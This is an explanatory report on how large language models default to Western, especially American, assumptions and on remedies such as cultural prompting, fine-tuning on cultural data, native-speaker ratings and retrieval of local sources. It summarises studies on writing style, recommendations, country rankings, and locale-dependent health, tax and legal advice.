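Both groups wrote more like the draft they received, and they changed most when its style was unlike their own. This is stronger evidence that the drafts caused the change than the Indian experiment provides, because reversing the style of the draft reversed the change. It also shows that the effect isn't specific to Western AI, since an apologetic draft made American emails less typically American.

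On average, between 87% and 95% of each final email came from the draft, so the email's style was mostly the draft's. This helps explain the size of the shift, since a draft that differs more from someone's usual writing will almost automatically produce a larger change.

Sakai and colleagues also chose the drafts to maximize the contrast. They generated 54 with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then used the scenarios in which the most and least indirect drafts differed most. At least one of the direct drafts came from an English prompt and was translated for the Japanese participants. Drafts written from Japanese prompts were usually more indirect, with 10.5 softening expressions per 100 words compared with 7.8 for English prompts. A Japanese employee who asks for a draft in Japanese would therefore probably see a smaller shift than in the experiment.

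Nobody sent these emails, so the study can't show whether a supervisor would have found the direct ones rude. It does suggest that Japanese users would be more exposed to a mismatch than Americans, since 96.6% of the Japanese participants asked for a draft both times, compared with 64% of the Americans. Some of the Americans said they preferred to express themselves in their own words. The main results leave out people who didn't request both drafts. If people in Japan and India use more AI text than Americans do, even a slight slant in that text will affect more of what they write.

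### Changes over longer periods

Each experiment lasted a single session. Sakai and colleagues point out that the experiments don't show whether repeated use would change how people write without AI, and call for studies that follow writers before, during and after a period of use. Research on Americans can't answer this question for other cultures either. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), for example, recruited only native English speakers living in the United States and describes the effect on other languages and cultures as a key question for future research.

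Scientific articles provide evidence over several years, though not about the same writers. In *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?*, Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025) examined 5.65 million English-language articles published between 2021 and 2024, each with at least one author based in a non-English-speaking country. They looked for signs of AI assistance by searching the titles and abstracts for words linked to AI writing that had become at least four times as common since 2021. They then measured how similar each title and abstract was to those of American articles in the same field and year.

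Articles with these signs became more similar to American ones after ChatGPT's release, relative to other articles from non-English-speaking countries. The increase was 0.15% in 2023 and 0.4% in 2024. Both figures are tiny (the 2024 increase is about a tenth of a standard deviation), and the method can't fully separate writing style from subject matter. But the pattern held when the researchers compared the articles only with American ones from 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

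The change was largest for teams from a single country whose language is very different from English, and for articles in less prominent journals. Filimonovic and colleagues interpret this as a sign that AI is lowering a language barrier. These scientists often can't get help from an English-speaking colleague or afford a professional editor, and a scientist writing for an international journal may want to sound American. The researchers did not test whether AI help made journals more likely to accept these articles, so the benefit, like the harm, is inferred. They also leave open whether the change reflects inclusion or dependence on a single standard.

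The same change may be less welcome in an email or a personal essay. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) notes that programs that change a text's style often treat nonstandard varieties of English as mistakes to correct. A Nigerian or Indian writer may want help with grammar without losing expressions that local readers understand.

### Advice on where to study and travel

The evidence on recommendations comes from models' answers, not from people who followed them. Rienecker and colleagues found that chatbots recommended Stanford more often than any other university when the question named no country. In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested whether stating the student's nationality would produce a wider range of recommendations.

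Researchers created 360 imaginary students by combining 40 nationalities, three levels of wealth and three genders. For each student, they asked three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, for three master's programs with a good chance of acceptance. Depending on the model, 52% to 80% of the recommendations were for universities in the United States and the United Kingdom. Those countries have about 19% of the universities in the international ranking the researchers used.

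These results show that the models gave little weight to nationality even when the prompts stated it. They don't show which country the models assume when they have no such information. When the prompts also asked for "regionally accessible" universities, scores improved for Nigeria and Ghana but fell to zero for South Africa and the Philippines.

India and Brazil scored zero with all three models, with or without the request. Shailya and colleagues write that this makes India "completely invisible", but that is partly a result of their formula:

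representation score = √(coverage of a country's universities × reputation of those recommended)

The score combines coverage and reputation, and a zero for either makes the whole score zero. Llama's coverage figure for India works out to one of the country's 46 ranked universities, which is very poor but not zero. Its overall score for India was zero because that university had a reputation score of zero.

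It is also hard to say how many local universities a good list should contain. The researchers measured accessibility with this formula:

accessibility = e^(−λ × distance in km)

Distance is measured between the two countries' capitals, and λ is 0.0001 for wealthy students, 0.0005 for those in the middle and 0.001 for poor ones. A university in a country 6,000 km away scores 0.55 for a wealthy student and 0.002 for a poor one. The formula leaves out fees, visas and scholarships, and the researchers acknowledge that the values of λ don't come from real costs.

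Many students want to study abroad, and Shailya and colleagues cite a widespread belief in developing countries that foreign degrees are better and lead to better jobs. A student in Lagos who hopes to work in London may be happy with a list of British programs. The advice is more likely to harm a student who has no strong preference, assumes the list is neutral and never learns of a good program nearby. Nobody followed real students to see how often this happens.

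Travel advice has similar gaps. In *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) collected 280 answers to questions such as "I like art. Which city should I visit?" to look for *erasure by omission*, or leaving a culture out altogether. None of the answers mentioned a city in eight of the world's 22 regions, including West, East and Central Africa, Central Asia and the Caribbean.

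Cities in Southern Europe appeared in 49% of the answers, cities in Western Europe and East Asia in 41% each, and cities in North America in 22%. East Asian cities appeared much more often than North American ones, so this is not simply a preference for the West. The models also left out most of Europe. London was the only Northern European city they mentioned, and Paris made up 94% of the mentions in Western Europe.

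Leaving cities out is a bigger problem when every user gets the same few recommendations, even though any short list must omit nearly all cities and many tourists do want to see Paris. These omissions may also harm people who never used the model, such as hotel owners in Accra or Tashkent who lose visitors. Qadri and colleagues point out that demand for travel varies by market, so advice that suits one country's travelers may be less useful to others. They did not measure bookings or ask travelers what they thought.

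### How models describe and rank places

A model's output can also mention a place but include very little about it, reducing a complex culture to a one-sided account. Qadri and colleagues call this *erasure by simplification*. It is broader than the stereotyping of characters in generated stories, because an account can be narrow even when each detail is accurate.

In one study, a model wrote 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities. Three people read each description and recorded which themes it covered. For example, a description of Santiago's cathedral and main square counted as culture, and one that called Lagos a commercial center counted as economy.

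Eight of the ten cities with the most cultural descriptions were in the West, while nine of the ten with the fewest were in Africa and Asia. Seven of the ten cities with the most economic descriptions were in Africa and Asia. The researchers compare this with older Western media, which often portrayed Europe as civilized and Africa as in need of development.

Descriptions of African cities still mentioned culture slightly more often than the economy (21.4% versus 20%), so they were unusual only in comparison with descriptions of cities on other continents. The economic theme included growth and trade as well as poverty, so writing about a city's economy isn't necessarily negative. The study does show that someone who asks about an African city is less likely to read about its art and buildings than someone who asks about a European one.

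Direct comparisons between countries produce a clearer ranking. In *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham sent GPT-4o mini 20.3 million questions in English between March and May 2025, many of them in the form "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" The researchers covered 311 qualities, including safety, the intelligence of the people and the quality of the bread, and also compared states, cities and neighborhoods.

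For each quality, the model compared every pair among 197 countries twice, with the order reversed the second time, which took 38,612 questions. A country gained a point if the model chose it both times, lost a point if the model chose the other country both times, and scored nothing if the two answers differed. Scores could therefore range from −196 to 196.

In the comparison of where people are smarter, the top group included every high-income country, along with China and India. Most African countries were in the lowest group, and Chad came last. France ranked first for both bread and artistic people, while sub-Saharan Africa and the Arabian Peninsula ranked low for bread despite their own baking traditions. Some of the lowest-ranked places in these two comparisons were very small, such as Brunei and the Marshall Islands, which suggests that a lack of text about a place can lower its ranking.

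Kerche and colleagues suggest several reasons for these rankings, though they describe them as their own interpretation and had no access to the model's training data. A model has more text about some places than others, and it may repeat common word pairings, such as "smart" with "Finns". It may also rely on things that are easy to count. If it uses museums to measure art and Michelin stars to measure good food, places that international organizations have already rated will do better.

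The researchers also required the model to choose, instructing it to reply with only a name and adding, "You have to pick one." About 16% of the country comparisons still ended in a tie or a refusal, most often when the questions were insulting. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in the ordinary way which country is best, it discussed several criteria and listed a number of countries, all of them rich. The preference remained, but a user would not have seen a ranking with Chad at the bottom.

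The study's rankings show that ChatGPT's answers reflect global inequalities. The University of Oxford (2026) announced the study with the headline claim that ChatGPT amplifies them, but showing this would require evidence that people act on the answers, for example when deciding where to invest or whom to hire. The unequal treatment also occurs within cities, including in rich countries. According to a University of Kentucky summary, rankings of neighborhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro closely followed existing social and racial divisions.

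### Health, law and education

A wrong assumption about a user's country can do more serious harm when the user asks about an illness, a legal problem or an exam. The tests of emergency numbers and of questions about law and government show that models make such assumptions, but they do not show how many people called the wrong number or missed a deadline as a result.

Some wrong assumptions are easier to spot than others. If a chatbot tells someone in Britain that their fasting blood sugar should be below 100, the number will look strange and the person may check it, because British laboratories use a different unit, in which the same limit is about 5.6. A date such as "03/04" is easier to misread because it looks normal everywhere, but it means March 4 in the United States and April 3 in Britain and India.

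Drug names can cause confusion too. Americans know paracetamol as acetaminophen or by the brand name Tylenol. A person in India who follows a model's advice to take Tylenol may not realize that their cold medicine already contains the same drug, and could take too much.

Legal advice based on the wrong country's law can look correct. A tenant in Nairobi who asks how much notice a landlord must give may get a plausible number of days that comes from American law.

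These examples show how harm could occur, but a person who can't afford a lawyer or reach a doctor may still be better off with a mostly right answer than with none. That depends on the question, because general advice about a fever applies in more countries than a rule about eviction does.

Western-centric defaults may also affect which ideas students encounter. McKenna and Tshuma argue that a student who asks a chatbot about African development is more likely to read about the World Bank's approach than about the work of Walter Rodney, a Guyanese historian, or Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni, a Zimbabwean scholar of colonialism. This is plausible given how much the World Bank publishes online, but they do not report a count of which authors the models cite.

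If a student asks for Rodney's view by name, the model will probably describe it, but this only helps students who already know of him. McKenna and Tshuma want students to learn to question whose knowledge a reply represents, and they want universities to make sure that African scholarship appears where students look for information. They don't want universities to ban chatbots.

### The work of providing context

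An American who asks about taxes, school or dinner can often get a suitable answer without naming their country. The gap in everyday advice that CultureLens reports suggests that people elsewhere often have to name theirs or correct the reply.

Agarwal and colleagues looked for this extra work in the records of their experiment. When Indians wrote about a public figure, the first name the model suggested was never the one they chose, and nearly all the first suggestions were Western. The model sometimes still suggested the wrong people after the writer had typed the first letters of a name. The researchers did not report the same analysis for Americans, who may also have often seen a wrong first suggestion because there are so many celebrities to choose from.

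They also report that Indians changed at least one suggestion in 63.5% of their texts, compared with 59.4% for Americans. They call this difference highly significant, but their test treated 100 repeated samples of the same texts as independent evidence. The difference is no larger than the uncertainty in either figure, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that Indians had to make more corrections.

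The extra work is usually small for a single question to a chatbot, since typing "I live in Kenya" takes a few seconds. Giving this context is harder when the model is part of another product, such as an email program that completes sentences, because there may be nowhere to state a country. The writer then has to reject unsuitable suggestions or type enough for the model to infer the context.

Users who don't know that the answer depends on missing context are probably the least able to provide it. An accountant in Manila knows that tax rules differ between countries and will mention the Philippines, but someone filing a tax return for the first time may not, and is also less likely to notice that the answer describes American rules. Migrants face a similar difficulty because they may write in the language of one country but need the rules of another, which they are still learning. Students,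 patients and people with a legal problem often turn to a chatbot because they lack the knowledge to correct its answers.

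## Giving the model a country, a language or a location

When a prompt doesn't name a country, a chatbot can ask for one, list the answers for several, infer it from the user's language, name or location, or rely on the user to state it. Suppose Priya, who grew up in India and now lives in Australia, asks in English when the tax year ends. The right answer for her is June 30.

| What the chatbot does | Likely reply | Result for Priya |
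|---|---|---|
| Asks | "Which country do you pay tax in?" | Right, after one more message |
| Lists several answers | December 31 in the US, April 5 in Britain, March 31 in India | Useful only if the list includes Australia |
| Uses the language | December 31, the US date | Wrong, and a question in Hindi would probably get India's date |
| Uses her name | March 31, India's date | Wrong |
| Uses her location | June 30 | Right, unless she is traveling |
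| Relies on her to state it | June 30 if she mentions Australia, perhaps December 31 if not | Depends on whether she knows it matters |

Asking which country the user means is the safest choice here, but most questions don't depend on the country, and a chatbot that always asked would be tiresome. Using Priya's location gives the right date for her Australian taxes, but it would give the wrong one if she were asking about a tax return for a flat she still owns in India.

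### Telling the model which country to answer for

Stating the country in the prompt is called *cultural prompting*. Users can do it themselves, or a developer can add the country to the model's instructions. Tao and colleagues, who placed OpenAI's models on a map of national values, tested cultural prompting for 107 countries and territories. They told each model to answer the survey as an average person born and living in a particular country.

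Naming a country in the prompt brought the answers of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o closer to those of that country's people in 71% to 81% of cases. The average distance between GPT-4o's answers and those of a country's people fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and the distance for Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. The share of countries that improve doesn't show how much they improve. For example, the much older GPT-3 moved closer to 80% of the countries, but its average distance fell only from 2.39 to 2.11.

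The prompt made the results worse for other countries. GPT-4o's distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and it also moved more than two units away from Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland. Tao and colleagues observe that the model's default was already close to these European countries, but that it reflected their values poorly when asked to.

Finland's distance was so small at the start that it had little room to fall, but that doesn't explain why it rose so much. The model may be exaggerating what it has learned about Finns, which would be a form of stereotyping. Taiwan's distance rose from 2.40 to 3.94, so it wasn't small to begin with, and its rise needs a different or additional explanation.

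### Newer models

Luther and Brown also tried cultural prompting on the eight models they had tested with Hofstede's survey, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. It reduced the total distance from the six countries for seven of the eight models. DeepSeek-V3.1's total fell by 24%, from 1,037 to 792, while the totals for GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 fell by 6% or less. Llama 3.1 moved further from five of the six countries.

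The prompts for France had the opposite of the intended effect. The models' combined distance from France rose from 1,310 to 1,489, and all eight ended up closer to the United States than to France. Their combined distance from the United States was 909 when they answered for France, almost the same as when they answered for the United States (892). Luther and Brown take this as a sign that the models treat the United States as the dominant Western culture. The models may represent Westerners in general but French people only vaguely, although one survey is not enough to confirm this.

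### Letting a program write the prompt

The wording of a cultural prompt affects how well it works, so *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Michalak and colleagues, 2026) used a program to search for better wording. The researchers, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, repeated the map test on five models that anyone can download. The prompt they wrote themselves was "You are a citizen of" followed by the country.

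The search program, DSPy, had a language model propose alternative instructions. The model under test then answered the survey with each instruction for a set of training countries, and the program looked for the best one:

best instruction = the one with the smallest average distance from the training countries

The researchers scored the winning instruction on countries that the search had not used. They repeated this five times, holding back a different fifth of the countries each time. The table shows the average distance from a country:

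| Model | No country | Handwritten prompt | Prompt found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The handwritten sentence helped all five models, which extends Tao and colleagues' result beyond OpenAI's commercial models. The search improved on that sentence for four of the five.

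The last column shows the most successful of four versions of the search, which used a large model to propose the wording. Across all four versions and five models, the search beat the handwritten sentence in only 8 of 20 comparisons, and it never did for Llama 3.3. Results for some countries got worse when the average improved.

The search also tuned the prompt on the same ten questions that the researchers used for scoring, an advantage it wouldn't have in ordinary use. A prompt that brings a model's survey answers closer to Jordan's averages won't necessarily produce better advice for a Jordanian. Eren and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests on longer tasks such as summarizing documents.

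### What the language of the question reveals

A question in Chinese or Portuguese gives the model a clue about the user without any extra effort. In their study of the United States and China, Luther and Brown compared this clue with naming the country. The table shows six models' combined distance from the Chinese survey results:

| Prompt | Distance from China |
|---|---|
| English, no country | 1,350 |
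| Chinese, no country | 1,145 |
| Chinese, answering for China | 1,059 |
| English, answering for China | 948 |

Asking in Chinese helped, but naming China in an English prompt helped about twice as much. Naming China in a Chinese prompt helped less than naming it in an English one, so the two effects don't simply add together. DeepSeek's two models stayed closer to the United States than the other models did, even when the prompt named China.

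A model's fluency in a language is therefore a poor guide to whether it reflects the values of the people who speak that language. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) make the same point in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, which compares models' answers with opinion surveys.

Language has a clearer effect on ordinary advice. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, wrote 20 questions that didn't mention a culture, covering subjects such as health, business and education and based on what people had asked chatbots. They put the questions to five small and medium-sized models in English, Chinese, Hindi, Hebrew, Swahili and Brazilian Portuguese, and collected ten answers to each.

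A model judge scored the answers out of 5. Answers in Hindi, Hebrew and Swahili consistently scored lower than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese. To check whether the judge favored certain languages, the researchers translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher, which suggests that the Hindi answers had weaker content.

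Jain and Chopra translated all the answers into English and had the judge assign each one to a culture. The judge matched most of them to the culture associated with the original language. The same question about running a business could therefore get an answer set in India when asked in Hindi and one set in the West when asked in English.

This result probably overstates the difference. The judge had to choose one of six cultures (Western, Indian, Chinese, African, Latin American or Jewish), and the researchers don't describe an option for answers with no particular culture. The translations may also have kept traces of the original language. Even so, a user who switches from English to Hindi for more local advice may also get worse advice.

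Even a model that uses language cues well can't determine the locale from language alone, because so many countries share languages. A question in Spanish probably isn't about Japan, but it could be about Bolivia, Mexico or Spain. English narrows the options even less, partly because many people who write it at work live in countries where few people speak it at home. A migrant may also ask about Australian taxes in Hindi. Mor-Lan and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the locale as separate information rather than infer it from the language.

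### Clues in the conversation

A user's earlier messages often reveal more about where they live than their language does. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) created 4,992 English conversations to test whether models use such clues. In one, the user mentions buying a thermometer from Fnac, a French retailer. The model is then given a picture and has to state the temperature. The researchers checked whether it used Celsius or Fahrenheit, and ran similar tests with distances, speeds, room sizes and prices.

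With one clue to the user's country, the best models from four developers named it correctly about 80% of the time, and with two they were almost always right. They chose the right unit or currency much less often, although the prompt asked for an answer suited to the user. When the researchers told the models to work out the user's background before answering, the larger ones nearly closed this gap, but the smaller ones still had trouble.

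In the conversations with no clues, the models usually declined to guess the user's country when asked, but when they did guess, they most often chose the United States. One version of Qwen guessed it 94% of the time. The same models mostly answered in metric units, which Americans rarely use in daily life, but gave prices in dollars. They don't seem to choose one country and then apply all its customs. The dollar prices may be explained by a search of web text in which Miao and colleagues found "USD" about twice as often as all the other currencies in their test combined.

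### What models infer from a name

People often include their name when they ask for help with an email or a job application, and a model may treat it as a clue to their culture. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, tested 900 first names, 30 from each of 30 countries. They began each conversation with "My name is" and one of the names, then asked for suggestions about food, clothing and traditions without naming a culture.

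The researchers tested four open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and ran a smaller test on GPT-4o mini. A model judge decided whether each reply favored a particular country, and its decisions were 95% accurate on 300 replies that people had labeled. To isolate the effect of the name, Pawar and colleagues calculated:

name effect = share of replies favoring the country with the name − share without a name

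The effect of a name is the increase in the share of replies that favor the associated country. If 5% of replies favor Korea when the user gives no name and 45% do when the user has a Korean name, the effect is 0.40. In Llama, Korean and Russian names had effects between about 0.4 and 0.5. In some models, Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names slightly reduced suggestions from those countries. A system that relied on names would therefore work very unevenly across countries. Effects also varied among names from the same country, with a small number of names causing many of the culture-specific replies.

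Many names are used in several countries, but the models tended to link each to one dominant country. For "Carlos", Mexico scored 13% and the United States 11%, compared with less than 5% each for Brazil and Spain and about 1% for Portugal. For "Jun", Japan scored 20%, China 10% and the Philippines 3%.

Inferring a user's culture from their name can replace the Western default with a stereotype. Suppose a man named Min-jun asks what to wear to a wedding and a chatbot suggests a hanbok, the traditional Korean dress. The reply avoids assuming that he is American, but he may have lived in Toronto all his life and be going to a friend's wedding there. This error may be harder to correct than a US default because it implies something about who he is. For a user in Seoul, the same suggestion could be helpful. Pawar and colleagues measured how often models made such assumptions but not how often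 users welcomed them.

When the user gave no name, the models' suggestions drew most often on Japan and India, which fits Japan's lead in CROQ.

Some researchers try to stop models from guessing a person's culture. In *NORMCRAFT* (2026), one model writes cultural background for another to use in its answer, with the instruction "Do not infer cultural identities from names or language." This keeps the system from putting someone in a hanbok just because his name is Min-jun, but it also leaves fewer clues to work from when the prompt contains no other information about the user.

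### Locations, memory and local versions

Some chatbots store facts from earlier conversations in a *memory*. Pawar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that the most common fact in ChatGPT's memory is the user's name. A name that someone typed once to sign an email could therefore affect the dinner ideas the chatbot suggests later, without the user knowing why. Memory can also help. If it records that Priya lives in Australia, she doesn't have to repeat it, but she needs to be able to correct the entry when she moves.

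Location has the same advantages and risks. The developer who found that a model's instructions placed the user in the United States had not supplied that location. A wrong location may be worse than none, because it can keep the model from checking where the user is.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets out rules for adapting its models to different countries. Under these rules, localization may change the language or tone of an answer but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, the reply must state what kind of information is missing and why. OpenAI based these rules on its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave.

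These rules mainly guard against a local version that could distort facts to suit a government. They don't settle which country's facts ChatGPT should give when the user hasn't named one. Telling Priya that the tax year ends on June 30 and an American that it ends on December 31 doesn't distort any facts, because each answer is true of a different country.

OpenAI has also begun to adapt ChatGPT itself, and is testing a version for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum and teaching methods. Abdullahi reports a similar effort for the United Arab Emirates in *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market*, and expects local laws, culture and politics to shape such products. A national version removes the need to guess the country for most users, but someone other than the user then decides what counts as local. Most people in the Emirates are foreigners, so a version based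 on Emirati customs could suit them poorly.

### Which default is right?

A local default is easiest to justify for laws, dates and units, because usually one country's rule applies to the user. It is harder to justify for religion, family and politics, since people in the same country disagree about them. Miao and colleagues chose units for their test partly because units are relatively safe to adapt.

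On questions of values, a local default means the average answer of a country's people. GPT-4o's answers came very close to Jordan's average when the prompt named Jordan, but many Jordanians hold other views. A member of a religious minority, or someone who disagrees with most of their neighbors, could find the adapted answer less suitable than the original. Tao and colleagues' prompt also describes someone born and living in the same country, so it doesn't fit Priya.

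A neutral default would give everyone the same answer. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) leans toward this approach, treating answers that change with the language of the question as inconsistencies to reduce. The researchers made questions from BLEnD, the test of everyday knowledge, neutral by removing the country. For example, "What is a common snack for preschool kids in Algeria?" became "What is a common snack for preschool kids?"

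The second question is neutral, but no single snack can be a neutral answer. A model that gave the same one in every language would be consistent but wrong for most of the world's children. Neutral answers work better when one reply can serve several countries. For example, a recipe can give an oven temperature as 180 °C (356 °F), and a date can be written as "April 3", which means the same day everywhere, unlike "03/04".

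Health advice is a harder case. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* found that models rated the same description of depression as more severe in English than in Chinese, and were more likely to recommend a therapist in English. The difference matches one researchers had found in people, so it could count as adapting to the user's culture. But a bilingual person with the same symptoms would get less urgent advice in Chinese, and their choice of language doesn't show which view of mental illness they hold.

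Letting users choose avoids many of these problems, especially for people who belong to more than one culture. Priya may want Australian tax rules, Indian recipes and holidays from both countries. A single country setting can't express this, though a few sentences in the chatbot's memory could. But many people never change a setting or don't know that they need to.

A chatbot can combine these approaches by making a reasonable guess and stating it. Pawar and colleagues recommend that models tell users their assumptions so that users can correct them. "If you pay tax in Australia, the year ends on June 30" is only a few words longer than the date alone, and it lets users elsewhere notice a wrong guess.

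## Retraining, local data and regional models

Users can state their country only if they realize that the answer depends on it. With better defaults, they would not need to state it as often, so researchers have fine-tuned models on cultural data, trained them on local people's ratings and built models for particular regions. Developers can also connect a model to local sources. Most tests of these remedies name the culture in the question, so they measure how well a model answers questions about India or Egypt better than they measure which country its answers default to.

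### Surveys and social media as training data

In *CultureLLM*, an early project, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write several versions of 50 questions from the World Values Survey. They paired every version of a question with the same answer, which reflected the average view in one culture. For example, the Arabic answer to the statement that men make better political leaders than women was "strongly agree", while the English answer was "disagree". They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on this data separately for nine cultures, for about $6 each.

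The new models scored 8.1% higher than GPT-3.5 on average, but mostly on tasks such as detecting hate speech, offensive language and spam. The prompts also specified which culture each model should represent ("You are an Arabic chatbot"), so the results are almost no evidence of how it behaves by default. Training on a single average answer per culture, which for Arabic came from Jordan and Iraq, may also encourage stereotyping.

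*CultureBank* (2024) collected about 23,000 descriptions of customs from TikTok and Reddit, such as not tipping in Japan. Fine-tuning the open model Mixtral on some of these slightly raised its score for reflecting the relevant custom in its answers, from 66.9 to 68.7 out of 100. In 50 human comparisons, raters judged the fine-tuned model's answer more culturally aware 36% of the time and called a tie 49% of the time. They often found it hard to choose, partly because they didn't belong to the cultures described.

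### Training a model on its own mistakes

Feng, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *CulFiT*, got larger gains by targeting a model's errors in training. They had one model write questions and reference answers from existing collections of cultural facts, including CultureBank. The model being trained then answered the questions. The first model split both answers into claims and wrote a critique of anything missing or contradictory. It also translated the material into languages spoken in the relevant culture.

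The second model learned to produce the reference answer from the question, its own first attempt and the critique. This stage used about 25,000 examples in English and 20,000 in other languages. In a second stage, the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, which the researchers selected with this score:

precision = claims in the model's answer that match the reference ÷ all claims in the model's answer

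recall = claims in the reference that the model's answer covers ÷ all claims in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a model makes four claims about an Ethiopian coffee ceremony, and three of them are among the six claims in the reference answer, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.6.

The table shows how Llama 3.1 8B scored on BLEnD's questions about everyday life, in local languages, before and after this training:

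| Country or region | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 82.5% | 85.5% |
| United Kingdom | 76.5% | 83.3% |
| South Korea | 50.9% | 49.2% |
| Algeria | 40.7% | 45.8% |
| Nigeria (north) | 20.4% | 21.0% |
| Assam | 15.1% | 21.8% |
| West Java | 12.4% | 20.1% |
| Ethiopia | 8.3% | 12.3% |

The training raised the model's score for 15 of the 16 places in the test, and the model kept its general abilities. But it did little to make the scores more even. Britain gained almost as much as West Java, and the gap between the United States and Ethiopia shrank only from 74 points to 73.

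The average distance between Llama's answers to Hofstede's survey of values and people's answers also fell, from 175 to 135. Neither result shows whether the fine-tuned model would still give 911 as the emergency number in Spain.

### Filtering and labeling ordinary training data

Developers already have large sets of fine-tuning data, some of it about particular cultures. In *The Culture Funnel* (2026), Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues at the AI company Cohere tested whether developers could make better use of this data. They had a model label 5.6 million items from ten datasets by cultural content, subject, location and language.

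About 65% of the web documents had cultural content, compared with 12% of the fine-tuning prompts for the OLMo models and less than 1% of a dataset for teaching reasoning. The real drop is probably smaller, because the researchers labeled whole documents from the web but only the prompts in the other two, and a longer text is more likely to mention a culture. People who checked the labels also often disagreed about what counts as cultural. The location labels, which were much more reliable, show that the United States accounted for 18% of the cultural material in English that mentioned a place, more than twice the share of second-place India.

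The researchers then tried two ways of using the labels with small models of 3.35 billion parameters. In the first, they took a finished assistant and trained it further on only the cultural 15% of a fine-tuning dataset. In the second, they fine-tuned a base model on the whole dataset, with the labels attached to the prompts and answers. During training they left out many of the labels on the prompts, so the model had to learn to supply them itself. The table shows the change in percentage points:

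| Method | Judging manners (NormAd) | Everyday facts (BLEnD) | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training further on cultural items only | +0.2 | −0.8 | −5.0 |
| Adding labels to all the data | +8.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 |

Filtering barely helped and made the model worse at mathematics. Labels helped much more on NormAd, a test of judging whether someone's behavior is acceptable in a given country. The model learned to write labels, including one for the location, before its answer, which may have made the answer depend more on the country in question. That would explain why its judgments of manners improved and its factual knowledge didn't, since a label can't supply a missing fact. Sahu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

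The data was also limited. It consisted of 50,000 English prompts translated into 66 languages, so the Hindi and Swahili versions covered the same subjects as the English one.

The CultureLens experiments with Llama showed that fine-tuning can change a default, but none of the projects above tested their models' defaults with prompts that named no country.

### Ratings from native speakers

Preference training is the stage of post-training that uses ratings of several answers to the same question. Raters from the relevant culture can reward local knowledge and mark down foreign assumptions.

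For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected 3,490 questions, most of them about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. Native speakers rated answers from nine models on a scale of 1 to 10, and the researchers trained four smaller models on the best and worst answer to each question. The table shows the models' scores in the local language before and after training. GPT-4o scored the answers, and its ratings correlated closely with those of native speakers (0.93).

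| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Training on the cultural ratings raised every score, and usually worked better than training on general-purpose preference data, even when the general set was several times larger. Llama did best on local questions when half of its training pairs were about the local culture and half were about foreign ones.

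Guo and colleagues conclude that preference training strengthens models that already have knowledge of a culture but can't fix weak ones. Mistral's results fit this conclusion, but Llama's don't, because Llama started almost as low as Mistral in Chinese and gained more than any other model. A low score may mean that a model lacks cultural knowledge or that it has the knowledge but answers badly, and preference training is more likely to help with the second problem.

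The questions and ratings came mostly from two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese speakers. For PRISM (2024), about 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots, mainly in English, and rated the replies. About half of the prompts are cultural, according to Sahu and colleagues, but neither they nor Guo and colleagues trained a model on PRISM. There is good evidence that local ratings improve answers about a culture, but these studies don't show that ratings change which country a model assumes.

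### Looking up local sources

A model can look up local facts instead of storing them all, a method called *retrieval*. A program searches the web or a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Retrieval suits facts that change, such as tax thresholds, because a developer can update the documents without retraining the model.

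Retrieval is less suited to customs that people rarely write down. Guo and colleagues searched Google for their questions and scored the best of the first ten pages by the same method they used for the models:

| Type of question about China | Chinese people who knew the answer | Best web page (1–10) | GPT-4o (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proverbs, slang and language | 56% | 6.5 | 8.1 |
| Foods, places and other entities | 50% | 5.6 | 8.4 |
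| Everyday common sense | 100% | 2.9 | 9.0 |
| Social norms | 96% | 2.7 | 8.7 |

The web pages were most useful for questions that fewer local people could answer from memory. People look up unfamiliar proverbs, but few write explanations in Chinese of things everyone in China already knows. The pages also scored lower because they seldom answered the question directly. The researchers didn't test whether giving the pages to a model improved its answers.

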